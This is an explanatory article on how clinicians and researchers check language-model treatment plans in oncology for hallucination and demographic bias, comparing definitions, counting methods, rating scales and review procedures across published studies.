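# Hallucination and demographic bias in medical language models: how clinicians check generated treatment plans

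## Generated treatment plans and the two faults reviewers look for

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. If a doctor types in the details of a patient with cancer and asks what to do next, the model can write a treatment plan with drugs, radiation doses and follow-up visits. Researchers ask clinicians to check whether these plans are medically correct and whether they contain hallucination or demographic bias. Hallucination is content that the model made up or that nothing supports. Demographic bias is a difference in care that is linked to a patient's identity or social position, such as race, sex or income, and has no medical reason.

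The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) dictionary describes a *treatment plan* as a document covering the disease, the goal of treatment, the options and their side effects, and how long treatment should last. In studies of language models, the term usually means a specific recommendation for one patient's care, including doses. To write one, an oncologist has to combine the biology of the tumour, test results on it, earlier treatments and the harm they did, the patient's other illnesses and the current guidelines, as Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*.

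A clinical guideline is a set of published recommendations for a particular medical situation. Its authors systematically review the evidence and weigh benefits against harms, according to the US government's eCQI Resource Center in *Clinical practice guidelines (CPG)*. American cancer care usually relies on guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres, which calls them the most frequently updated in medicine in *About Clinical Practice Guidelines*. Lyu and colleagues cite 241 updates across 88 NCCN guidelines in 2024. They also cite a figure showing that the first treatment departs from the guideline for roughly 25% of colorectal cancer patients, so human practice is an imperfect standard too. Hospitals take new and complicated cases to a tumour board, a regular meeting where surgeons, oncologists, pathologists and other specialists agree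 on a plan, as NCI explains under *tumor board review*.

### What goes in and what comes out

In an invented case, the patient is a 58-year-old white woman who is past menopause. A surgeon has removed a 1.6 cm cancer from her left breast, with clear margins. The pathologist found no tumour in the lymph nodes, and a cancer of this size with clear nodes is stage I. The tumour has oestrogen receptors and does not overproduce the protein HER2. She has had no radiation or cancer drugs. Her doctor types all this into a language model and asks for a post-surgery treatment plan, with doses and a two-line summary.

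A reasonable answer would be about a page long and set out a plan to cure the patient. She receives radiation to the whole breast, with a limit on the dose to the heart. The schedule is either 40 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed dose) in 15 daily sessions over three weeks or, if she prefers, 26 Gy in five sessions over one week. A genomic test on the tumour helps determine whether chemotherapy is worth its side effects. She takes a hormone-lowering pill for at least five years and has a mammogram every year. The plan also includes a warning about sore skin and aching joints.

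For *Benchmarking GPT-5 in Radiation Oncology* (2025), Dinc, Sarkar and colleagues at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, built 60 vignettes, or short written cases, from patients treated that year. Two physicians condensed each record to the diagnosis, stage, other illnesses and treatment history. The team removed names and birth dates but kept age and sex. It then asked GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for the single most appropriate plan, including the treatment intent, radiation technique, dose, number of sessions, dose limits for nearby organs, expected side effects and follow-up. For an 83-year-old woman with locally advanced rectal cancer, GPT-5 proposed 50.4 Gy in 28 sessions alongside the drug capecitabine, then four cycles of combination chemotherapy, then surgery.

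Condensing a patient's chart into a vignette is a large part of the work. Puneeth Indurlal, an executive at American Oncology Network, told an oncology panel that a clinician may face hundreds of pages of hospital notes and that AI can help find the key detail in them faster (Gallagher, *AI Is a Copilot, Not a Decision Maker, Oncology Panel Says*, November 2026). A model that reads a vignette works from facts that a physician has already selected as important, so a good plan from a vignette does not guarantee a good plan from the raw chart.

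A model on its own can use only what was in its training data, so it will miss a guideline change made last month. The common remedy is retrieval, in which software looks up passages in guidelines or papers and gives them to the model while it writes. Lyu and colleagues used retrieval in GatorOnco, their prototype for colorectal cancer. They took the NCCN guidelines for colon and rectal cancer, which come as PDF files, and rewrote the branching flowcharts as stepwise rules. They split the text into chunks of about 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then indexed the chunks by meaning and by labels such as stage and site of metastasis. When GatorOnco lacks information partway through a case, it issues a search query. Generation pauses while the software adds the best-matching chunks to the model's input, then resumes.

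Retrieval makes invented references less likely, but it can still return a genuine guideline passage that has little to do with the patient. Samyukta Mullangi of OpenEvidence, whose medical search tool uses retrieval, told the panel that the tool fails mainly when a badly framed question brings up the wrong sources.

### Use in oncology in late 2026

No AI tool is approved to determine how doctors treat a patient with lung cancer, according to *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026), ASCO AI in Oncology's coverage of that year's World Conference on Lung Cancer. Mihaela Aldea, an oncologist at Gustave Roussy in France, said at the conference that AI already helps to review cases and propose options in routine practice. She and the other two presenters, a surgeon and a radiation oncologist, agreed that the clinician remains responsible.

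Informal use has grown much faster than approval. OpenEvidence had 355 monthly users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a summary of research that *JAMA* published in October 2026. Just over half of the queries (51.9%) concerned clinical decisions, mostly about treatment. The figures cover all specialties and do not separate out oncology. The researchers also found that clinicians often asked about fields outside their own, where they may be less able to catch mistakes. Johnetta Blakely, an oncologist on the November panel, described a milder example. Her rural practice now sees cancers that she once rarely treated, and she uses OpenEvidence to compare its information with what colleagues tell her. She would not let an AI agent place orders for her. OneOncology, a US network of cancer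 practices, is building the tool into its clinical software, according to an AJMC press release, *OneOncology Partners With OpenEvidence to Give Physicians Access Within Clinical Workflows* (2026).

Systems that draft a whole recommendation are further from clinical use. HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers, turns a tumour board briefing into a recommendation using guideline flowcharts and a store of more than 2,000 past board discussions. Its developers ran it for a month in a silent trial, in which its output had no influence on care. *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026), also from ASCO AI in Oncology, reports that it agreed with the board in 82.8% of 64 consecutive cases. In *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations*, De Almeida, Borges and colleagues (2026) tested seven set-ups on 72 real cases and judged the results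 clinically relevant but not good enough for unsupervised use. Lyu and colleagues likewise call GatorOnco a prototype. So for now, the main safeguard is a clinician reading the plan.

### How each fault hides

Suppose the plan for the woman with breast cancer adds a boost, an extra dose of radiation to the place where the tumour was, and justifies it by "lymphovascular invasion", meaning tumour cells in small vessels. The pathologist reported no such finding. This is a hallucination, and an easy one to miss, because boosts are common, the finding is common, and the sentence reads like thousands of real ones. (Studies disagree on how far beyond plain invention the word should reach.)

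Suppose the doctor then enters a second patient, a Black woman whose age, tumour and history match the first woman's in every detail. Her plan includes the three-week course of radiation but omits the one-week alternative. Both are accepted treatments, but the longer course means two more weeks of daily visits, with lost wages and travel costs, and nothing about her tumour explains why she wasn't given the choice. One such pair proves little because a model's answer to the same question can vary between runs, but if the pattern held over many pairs, it would be demographic bias.

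Some differences in treatment are appropriate. A 38-year-old woman with the same tumour would need different hormone treatment, because the usual pill for older women does not work by itself before menopause. Age and sex are medical facts as well as parts of a person's identity, and ignoring them would do harm, so Dinc and colleagues had good reason to keep both in their vignettes. The two cases they print in full contain nothing about race, income or insurance, so a plan written from either case cannot respond to those factors.

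Either fault is harder to see in a well-written plan. Lyu and colleagues had five oncologists score plans for 79 patients on a scale of 1 to 5, without telling them who or what had written each one. Plans from Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model that the team used as a baseline, scored 4.22 for readability, about the same as the oncologists' own plans at 4.19. For safety, the model's plans scored 2.72 and the oncologists' scored 4.22. In these ratings, at least, readability did not indicate safety. Stronger models produce safer plans, and GatorOnco, which the team built on the same small model, equalled the oncologists on safety.

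As plans improve, the remaining errors are surrounded by more correct text. Dinc and colleagues list several such errors. In one case of brain metastases, GPT-5 proposed two immunotherapy drugs, ipilimumab and nivolumab, on a dosing scheme that did not match the guidelines. In a lung case, the plan was acceptable except that it gave no number of chemotherapy cycles. In another, the plan listed outdated regimens alongside current ones, and the raters disagreed about it. The Erlangen team presents these as errors of correctness and omission, not as confirmed hallucinations, but an invented detail would be surrounded by correct text in the same way. The reviewers also based their scores on the two-line summary, which might leave out a wrong dose limit or a made-up reason in the full plan.

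Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it, adds to the difficulty of reviewing treatment plans. Matthew Kurian, an oncologist whom Nunnery interviewed for *Oncology's AI Adoption Hinges on Weighing Benefits vs Risks and Confronting Limitations* (2026), warned colleagues about it.

### One plan or two

A careful reviewer can in principle find a hallucination from a single plan, by checking the patient's details against the vignette, the recommendations against the guideline, and any cited trial against the literature. The vessel invasion in the example is a hallucination because it does not appear in the vignette. Real plans contain statements that are harder to judge, and a busy clinic may not have time to check them.

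Unequal treatment seldom leaves that kind of evidence. A reviewer could check each woman's radiation plan against the guideline, line by line, and pass both. Only someone who compares the two plans will notice that one patient got a choice and the other did not. In ordinary practice nobody does this, because the two patients come on different days and differ in many other ways. Some bias is visible in a single text, such as a stereotype or a false statement about a group's biology. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, therefore gave raters separate tasks, with six kinds of bias to look for. In one task, the rater reads a single answer. In another, called counterfactual, the rater reads the answers to two questions that differ only in details such as race, gender, income or place.

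### The Med-PaLM rating form

Pfohl and colleagues extended an earlier form from Google that had asked physicians to consider both concerns. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, introduced Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to answer medical questions, and evaluated it on more than multiple-choice exams. They took 140 questions of the kind the public asks, collected answers from clinicians and two models, and had a different panel of nine clinicians rate the answers without knowing their source.

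The panel used twelve items, which are printed in the preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). The first three cover agreement with scientific consensus and the extent and likelihood of harm. The next six cover signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The tenth is "Does the answer contain any content it shouldn't?", the eleventh covers missing content, and the twelfth covers information that is "inapplicable or inaccurate for any particular medical demographic". The team drew on focus groups and interviews with clinicians in Britain, the United States and India, then had three clinicians rate the same trial answers and revised the instructions until their ratings converged.

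On the tenth item, the panel found inappropriate or incorrect content in 18.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and 1.4% of the clinicians'. The figure was 16.1% for Flan-PaLM, the model the team adapted to make Med-PaLM, so the medical adaptation seemed to make this problem slightly worse. The adaptation also cut the share of answers that left out something important from 47.6% to 15.3%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that both changes came from longer answers, which leave out less but have more opportunities for error. Treatment plans are long answers, so the same trade-off probably applies to them. The 18.7% also includes content that is true but out of place, so it is not a hallucination rate.

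Med-PaLM did better on the bias item, where reviewers flagged 0.8% of its answers, compared with 7.9% of Flan-PaLM's and 1.4% of the clinicians'. With 140 questions, the rates for Med-PaLM and the clinicians amount to roughly one answer and two answers, and a single clinician rated each answer. Most of the questions gave no hint of who was asking, so the panel could not compare answers given to different patients. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged that the check was limited and suggested changing the demographic details in a prompt where the right answer should stay the same.

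Items of this kind remain in use. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026) compared models with clinicians on Kenyan primary care cases. For avoidance of demographic bias, the clinicians averaged 4.86 and the models between 4.91 and 4.94, all close to the maximum. The answers may have been that fair, or raters may seldom notice unfairness with an item like this. The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

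## What counts as a hallucination in a treatment plan

Researchers have not agreed on what "hallucination" covers in medicine, according to Heydari and Alavi's *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of 21 sources. Some researchers mean made-up content, while others include factual mistakes, conflicts with a source text, faulty reasoning or false citations. Heydari and Alavi add that these differences make it hard to compare studies or estimate how common hallucinations are.

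*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in models and tasks must explain some of this range, but the choice of definition or of what to count can by itself change a rate more than tenfold.

### Four tests and one sentence

Suppose the plan for the 58-year-old woman with breast cancer contains this sentence: "Because of her osteoporosis, she should take tamoxifen rather than an aromatase inhibitor, since tamoxifen protects bone after menopause." A footnote cites a clinical trial from 2016. Both drugs are hormone treatments taken as pills, and an aromatase inhibitor is the usual choice after menopause. Her vignette does not mention osteoporosis.

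A reviewer who applies a *record test* compares each sentence of the treatment plan with the patient's record and flags anything that contradicts the record or adds to it. Under this test, a sentence that says the patient has osteoporosis is a hallucination if the record doesn't mention the condition.

A *knowledge test* checks for medically false statements. A reviewer who uses only this test will pass the sentence, because tamoxifen helps preserve bone after menopause, aromatase inhibitors thin it, and doctors consider osteoporosis when choosing between the two.

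In a *guideline test*, the reviewer looks for the recommendation in a published guideline. Tamoxifen is a standard option for women past menopause who cannot take an aromatase inhibitor, so the sentence passes this test too.

In a *citation test*, the reviewer looks up the trial that the plan cites. Suppose the plan makes a claim about bone density and cites a real trial that compared five years of an aromatase inhibitor with ten but never measured bone density. The sentence fails because the trial does not support the claim. It would also fail if the trial did not exist, which the reviewer would probably discover sooner.

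So a team that relied on the knowledge and guideline tests would find no hallucination here, even though the plan moves the woman to a slightly less effective drug because of a disease she doesn't have. Conversely, if she had osteoporosis and the plan called for 200 mg of tamoxifen a day instead of the usual 20 mg, the sentence would pass the record test and fail the knowledge and guideline tests.

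Checking generated text against the patient's record works best for summaries, which should contain only what is in their source. A treatment plan has to go beyond the record because it recommends new care. The check can catch a false statement about the patient or a drug that conflicts with a recorded allergy, but it doesn't help clinicians judge most doses and schedules.

The record itself may also be wrong. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025) tested language models on 300 simulated vignettes, each with one fabricated detail, and counted how often the models elaborated on it. An answer that repeats the fabricated detail matches the record, so checking it against the record would not reveal the error.

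Reviewers can also apply the record test too strictly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, give an example in which a patient denied having "edema" and a model's summary said she denied leg swelling. They class the leg swelling as a hallucinated symptom because edema is swelling that can affect any part of the body, but another doctor might well accept it as a fair paraphrase.

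Good care sometimes departs from the guideline, so under a strict guideline test some decisions by human oncologists would count as hallucinations too. The result also depends on the edition, since a treatment missing from one edition may be recommended in the next. The well-known 12.5% hallucination rate for ChatGPT's cancer advice comes from a guideline test. The citation test is the easiest to defend, but it doesn't apply to the many sentences in a plan that cite nothing.

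### The broad definition of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues combine several of these tests, defining a medical hallucination as model output that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, in a way that could alter a clinical decision. This definition comes from the November 2025 revision of their paper. The definition in the first version, from March 2025, covered any misleading medical content.

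Counting logical inconsistencies as hallucinations is also useful. A plan might rule out chemotherapy in its first paragraph and then schedule blood tests before each chemotherapy cycle. The two parts cannot both be right for the same patient, but a reviewer who checked them separately might pass both, because each could be right for some patient.

The definition also covers many ordinary medical errors. The first version of the paper sorts hallucinations into twelve types. One is the "decision-making hallucination", an inappropriate treatment plan that results from flawed reasoning or misread data. The example is a drug wrongly described as safe in pregnancy. Another is the "input-conflicting hallucination", such as prescribing amoxicillin to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy. Doctors also make both mistakes, which hospitals call prescribing errors.

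Dinc and colleagues listed mismatched immunotherapy dosing among GPT-5's errors. It would count as a hallucination under this definition because it was unsupported and could change the patient's treatment. The outdated regimens they listed would probably count too. The missing number of chemotherapy cycles would not, at least on a plain reading, because the model wrote nothing that could be false.

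One of the twelve types of hallucination overlaps with demographic bias. A "bias-induced hallucination" reflects prejudice in the training data, and the example given is a claim that patients of a certain background rarely develop a certain condition. A study that used this list and also rated bias separately could count the same sentence as both a hallucination and bias.

Kim and colleagues' definition is narrower than a record test in one respect. If the plan stated that the woman had found the lump herself, when a mammogram had found it, the error would count as a hallucination under the record test but not under their definition, because no treatment would depend on it. Raters using their definition must therefore predict whether a false statement could change another clinician's decision, which is harder than checking whether the statement is in the chart.

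Kim and colleagues also had physicians examine the hallucinations that remained after the team applied techniques to reduce them, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning step by step. The physicians traced 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. In cancer care, a temporal failure might be a plan that treats a scan from before chemotherapy as if it showed the result of chemotherapy. Retrieval would be of limited use against such a mistake because the model already has the facts it needs.

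This finding rests on limited evidence. Heydari and Alavi note that the qualitative part of the study used only 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and that the raters agreed only moderately. The definition also affects the result, because a team that counts faulty reasoning as hallucination will find hallucinations caused by faulty reasoning. Counting only invented facts would exclude many of these errors.

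### Hallucination and confabulation in sarcoma plans

Some researchers try to keep the term "hallucination" narrow by adding a second term. *When AI joins the table* (Dehdab, Afat and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, on 138 patients with soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers that arise in tissues such as muscle and fat. The patients had been referred to the sarcoma tumour board at Tübingen University Hospital in Germany. GPT-4o received each patient's registration letter for the board, extracted the clinical facts and wrote a recommendation based on the German guideline.

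Two sarcoma experts scored the recommendations against the board's decisions and looked for two kinds of error, hallucination and confabulation. They defined hallucination as inventing clinical facts that were not in the input, and confabulation as fluent, plausible output that was factually wrong. The second term comes from psychiatry, where it refers to false memories that a person sincerely believes.

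The experts found two hallucinations and two confabulations. In one hallucination, GPT-4o described a translocation, which is an exchange of DNA between chromosomes, when the letter recorded extra copies of a gene called MDM2. Such genetic findings help to tell one type of sarcoma from another. In the other, the model assumed that the patient had already had surgery and therefore recommended postoperative radiotherapy. In one confabulation, the model recommended a PET-CT scan that the guideline did not support. In the other, it misread tumour marker tests that doctors had ordered because the patient had once had rectal cancer.

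The distinction is roughly the one between the record test and the other tests. The PET-CT scan fits it well, but the other cases fit less well. The invented operation was fluent, plausible and factually wrong, so it also meets the definition of a confabulation. The misread tumour markers concern the patient's own history, where the experts otherwise looked for hallucinations. Dehdab and colleagues report how well the experts agreed on the scores, but not how well they agreed on these labels. In their discussion, they describe hallucinations and confabulations together as reasonable-sounding output that lacks support in the data or the guidelines.

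Other doctors distinguish hallucination from confabulation differently. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate* describes an exchange in which a letter writer named Thornton gave citing nonexistent references as an example of confabulation. Under the Tübingen definitions, an invented trial would seem to be a fabricated fact and therefore a hallucination. A study's use of either word doesn't reliably show what it counted, so readers need to check its definitions.

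The larger problem is that many faults fall under neither label. The experts judged that 32 of the 138 recommendations put treatments in an inappropriate order, for example surgery before a drug treatment that should have come first. Of the 64 chemotherapy regimens they assessed, 18 were incorrect or non-standard. These recommendations lost points, but almost none counted as a hallucination or a confabulation.

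The same set of plans can therefore yield very different rates. Counting only fabricated facts gives 2 of 138, or 1.4%. Adding the confabulations gives 2.9%. Kim and colleagues would probably count a wrong treatment order as output that lacks clinical support and could alter a decision, in which case the rate is at least 23%.

### Labels for type, severity and omission

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed system for summaries of consultations, which suit the record test better than plans do. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has a product that writes clinical notes, so they had a commercial interest in the results. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments, varying the prompt and the workflow, and used 25 transcripts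 in each, which produced 450 notes.

Two doctors read each note and searched the transcript for evidence supporting each sentence, using software that highlighted the closest matches. They labelled unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also read the transcript sentence by sentence and marked an omission wherever the note lacked something clinically relevant. When the two disagreed, a senior clinician decided.

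Each hallucination then received one of four types:

- **Fabrication** is information with no basis in the transcript, like the osteoporosis in the tamoxifen example. It made up 43% of the hallucinations.
- **Negation** is the denial of a clinically relevant fact, and made up 30%. Wael Salloum of the clinical AI firm Mendel described a typical case to MDedge, in which a patient has drug allergies and the summary reads "no known drug allergies".
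- **Contextual** errors, at 17%, mix up unrelated topics, for instance by attaching advice about one illness to another.
- **Causality** errors, at 10%, give a cause that nobody stated. A note might blame a patient's tiredness on radiation when the doctor had offered no explanation.

The doctors also graded each error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise. The team then rated the possible harm from major errors on a five-level scale, from "minor" to "catastrophic", based on rules for medical devices. The level depends on how serious the injury would be and how many patients it would affect, so the death of one patient ranks one level below the death of several. Finally, the team combined the level of harm with the likelihood of the error to estimate the risk.

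Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of these, 84 (44%) were major. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section, which is worrying because colleagues and patients act on its instructions. The omission rate was 3.45% (1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences), and 286 of the omissions (17%) were major.

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more frequent that the notes contained more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, so missing content could be the bigger danger for a patient. The two percentages can't be meaningfully added together, because the hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the notes and the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts.

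The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. One experiment, in which GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes. Another set-up with the same model produced only 3 in 25 notes, so the hallucination rate depended heavily on how the team used the model. Notes that clinicians wrote from the transcripts contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's notes.

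Researchers can also count omissions separately in treatment recommendations. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) compared single language models with a system of several cooperating models on stroke cases. The cooperating system reduced the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. Unlike the adaptation behind Med-PaLM, it reduced both faults, which a single combined score would not have shown.

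### Claims, sentences, plans and ratings

Even with a fixed definition, a team has to decide what to count. Suppose a model writes 20 treatment plans of 30 sentences each, and every sentence makes two claims. Twelve sentences, spread over ten of the plans, contain one invented claim each. Three clinicians rate every plan as a whole, and two of them notice the problem in each faulty plan. The rates are as follows.

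| Unit of counting | Number flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 12 | 1,200 | 1% |
| Sentence | 12 | 600 | 2% |
| Rating | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Plan | 10 | 20 | 50% |

All four rates describe the same twelve errors. The rate per plan also depends on how many clinicians must agree. If the team counted a plan as faulty only when all three flagged it, the rate would be zero.

If each sentence has a probability *p* of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, a text of *n* sentences has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of containing at least one. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied averaged about 29 sentences, so with *p* at 1.47%, about 35% of them would contain a hallucination. The real share was probably somewhat lower, because hallucinations clustered in the notes from the worst experiment. At the same error rate, a treatment plan of 60 sentences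 would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes a citation test of GPT-4 (now an old model) with retrieval. The sources failed to support 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its full responses contained at least one unsupported statement. In a Mendel study reported by MDedge, GPT-4o and Llama-3 summarised patient records, and almost every summary contained at least one hallucination.

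The Mendel result sounds far worse than 1.47% partly because it is a rate per summary rather than per sentence. But at 1.47% per sentence, a summary would need about 200 sentences to have a 95% chance of containing a hallucination. Unless the summaries were that long, the models must have made more errors or the reviewers counted more things as errors.

A hallucination rate per sentence helps compare models whose answers differ in length. But a clinician who must approve or reject a whole plan needs the rate per plan, preferably with the number of major errors in each plan.

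### Narrow or broad

The argument for a narrow definition is that other people can repeat the measurement. If a hallucination is a statement about the patient that the record does not support, reviewers can look for the same thing without agreeing on the best treatment, and someone else can check their work against the same record years later.

A narrow definition of hallucination can make a poor set of plans look safe. In the sarcoma study, such a definition gives a hallucination rate of 1.4%, but nearly a quarter of the plans had treatments in the wrong order. A narrow definition also does not remove all disagreement. Asgari and colleagues still needed a senior clinician to settle disputes over transcripts that both reviewers could read.

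Supporters of a broad definition can answer that wrong treatment harms patients, whatever its origin. A woman who receives an outdated dose is no better off because a real guideline once recommended it. A definition like Kim and colleagues' therefore covers more of what a hospital needs to know before it uses a model.

A "hallucination rate" that includes every consequential mistake is an error rate. To measure it, raters must decide what the right treatment would have been, and oncologists often disagree about that. The broad label also groups together errors that need different fixes. Checking the chart can catch an invented operation and checking a current guideline can catch an outdated dose, while a plan that puts treatments in the wrong order may require better reasoning from the model.

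It is better to define hallucination narrowly and report other errors alongside it, each with a severity grade. Asgari and colleagues did something similar for summaries, but reviewers of a treatment plan also need to check it against the guideline and the cited publications.

The reviewer would record the osteoporosis in the tamoxifen sentence as a major fabrication, because it changed the choice of drug. They would record the reference as a minor citation error, since tamoxifen does protect bone, and tamoxifen as an accepted treatment. The oncologist would then know to recheck the chart before prescribing the drug.

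## How clinicians review a generated plan

To compare a language model's treatment plans with its oncologists' plans, a hospital might pick 40 past patients, including the 58-year-old woman with breast cancer. For each patient, it collects one plan from the model and one from an oncologist, then asks three other oncologists to review all 80 plans. A weakness in any step of the review can hide errors or make one set of plans look better than it is.

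### Preparing the cases

Someone first condenses each patient's chart into a vignette for the model. Reviewers who see only the vignette can catch a finding the model made up, such as the vessel invasion, but they can't catch what the vignette left out. If the woman once had a blood clot in her leg and the vignette omits it, the model may recommend tamoxifen, which raises the risk of clots, and the reviewers will have no reason to object. With the full chart, they could find the problem, but they would have far more to read.

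Lyu and colleagues report that, for the test of GatorOnco, at least two oncologists independently marked the relevant facts in each case. The oncologists met to settle disagreements, and a senior oncologist decided any that remained. Where a doctor's original plan was incomplete or clearly wrong, the oncologists completed or corrected it. So the doctors' plans used in the comparison were probably somewhat better than the ones in the charts.

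De Almeida and colleagues took their 72 breast cancer cases from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, where five medical students wrote the summaries under a physician's supervision. The team included only patients whose notes contained enough information and a clear treatment decision. This avoids disputes over missing facts, but it also excludes the incomplete charts that a model would be given in practice.

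Software can condense a patient's chart, but someone then has to check the summary. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, GPT-4o used retrieval to summarise the histories of breast cancer patients from PDF files. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases, and 45% of the summaries were not thorough enough. Some tools cannot take in a long chart. The tool in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined.

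### Hiding who wrote the plan

Blinding means that the reviewers don't know who or what wrote each plan. It protects against oncologists marking a plan down because a computer wrote it, or going easy on it because a colleague did. The plans are shown in random order because reviewers get tired and their standards drift as they read. If all the model's plans came last, they would be judged differently from the rest.

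Lyu and colleagues did both, shuffling 237 plans (three for each of 79 patients) before five oncologists scored them. But the raters may often have guessed from the style who wrote a plan, because the doctors' plans came from clinical notes and the raters found the AI plans better organised and easier to read. According to the paper's list of contributions, two of the five raters had also helped to review and annotate the patient cases, so they might have recognised some of the doctors' plans.

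To keep raters from knowing who wrote each plan, a team can put all the plans under the same headings and recruit raters who have never seen the cases. The team can check this blinding by asking the raters at the end to guess who wrote each plan. The blinding worked if they guess no better than chance.

Blinding does not correct for habits that the raters and the model share. All five raters worked at the University of Florida's health system, and GatorOnco had been trained on 166 billion tokens of that system's clinical text. A plan that follows local custom would look right to them, whoever wrote it, but an oncologist from another hospital might score it lower.

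Researchers sometimes give up blinding on purpose. In *What matters when generative artificial intelligence enters the clinic*, Ehsan, Jang and colleagues (2026) had two radiation oncologists test ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on real cases with the identifying details altered. The physicians used each chatbot's own website so that they could ask follow-up questions as they would at work. They therefore always knew which chatbot they were scoring, a risk of bias that the team accepted for the sake of realism.

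Including plans written by doctors is as important as hiding who wrote each plan. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians. Without the second count, the inaccuracies could have seemed to be a problem specific to the software.

### Checking the plan line by line

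A reviewer checks the woman's plan against her record, the guideline and the cited papers, and finds no vessel invasion in the pathology report. The reviewer then goes through the guideline to see whether the plan has left out anything this patient needs.

Old cases need extra care at the guideline step, because a reviewer who checks a doctor's 2015 plan against the current guidelines may mark it down unfairly. Lyu and colleagues used records going back to 2012, and oncologists updated older plans before the team trained GatorOnco on them.

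De Almeida and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a line-by-line check can find. One oncologist tried to verify every claim in ten plans by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, and found 75 errors:

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Right recommendation, wrong justification | 17 |
| Wrong or imprecise recommendation | 15 |
| Real reference that does not support the claim | 12 |
| Missing recommendation | 12 |
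| Overconfident statement | 8 |
| Incomplete justification | 5 |
| Outdated claim | 4 |
| Reference to a document that does not exist | 2 |

A reviewer who only confirmed that each reference existed would have caught 2 of the 14 faulty references. The most common error was a wrong justification, which a reviewer would have missed by reading the recommendations without the reasoning. This kind of justification may not harm the first patient, but a doctor who believes it could apply it to the next patient and prescribe the wrong drug.

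One oncologist read ten generated plans and found 75 errors. The plans had already been through an automatic fact-checker, a second AI agent that could search the web and the medical literature, but it had not removed these errors. Ten plans are a small sample, and nobody else checked whether all 75 were really errors or whether the oncologist had missed any.

### General scales

After checking a plan, the reviewer turns her findings into a score. Many studies use general scales, with the same broad questions for every plan. Lyu and colleagues asked reviewers to score each plan from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on five dimensions, including currency, which means agreement with the current guideline. The baseline model was Llama 3.1 8B.

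| Dimension | GatorOnco | Oncologists | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.09 | 4.11 | significantly lower |
| Currency | 4.04 | 3.98 | significantly lower |
| Safety | 4.22 | 4.22 | 2.72 |
| Readability | 4.46 | 4.19 | 4.22 |
| Completeness | 3.91 | 3.52 | 3.77 |

GatorOnco and the oncologists were statistically level on correctness, currency and safety. GatorOnco did significantly better on readability and completeness.

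The team also combined the five dimensions into a composite score, using a statistical model that adjusted separately for each rater and case so that a strict rater or a hard case would not distort the comparison. GatorOnco scored 0.136 points higher than the oncologists. In the table, the five differences between GatorOnco and the oncologists add up to 0.70, or 0.14 per dimension, and readability and completeness account for 0.66 of that total. There was almost no difference on the dimensions that matter most to a patient. Llama's plans also averaged higher than the oncologists' on completeness despite their poor safety score, so high completeness scores may partly reflect length.

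Raters did not score hallucination or demographic bias separately. A plan that invented a vessel invasion to justify a boost might get a 3 for correctness, but so might a plan that named an old drug regimen, and the scores wouldn't show which plan contained the invention. Scores for single plans also couldn't show that one patient had been offered fewer options than another. The results therefore support the conclusion that GatorOnco's plans were about as good as the doctors' overall, but they don't show how often either fault occurred.

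Researchers have adapted older rating scales to include hallucination. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9, a version of an existing scale for doctors' notes that accounts for hallucinations and omissions in text written by language models. It applies to summaries, not treatment plans.

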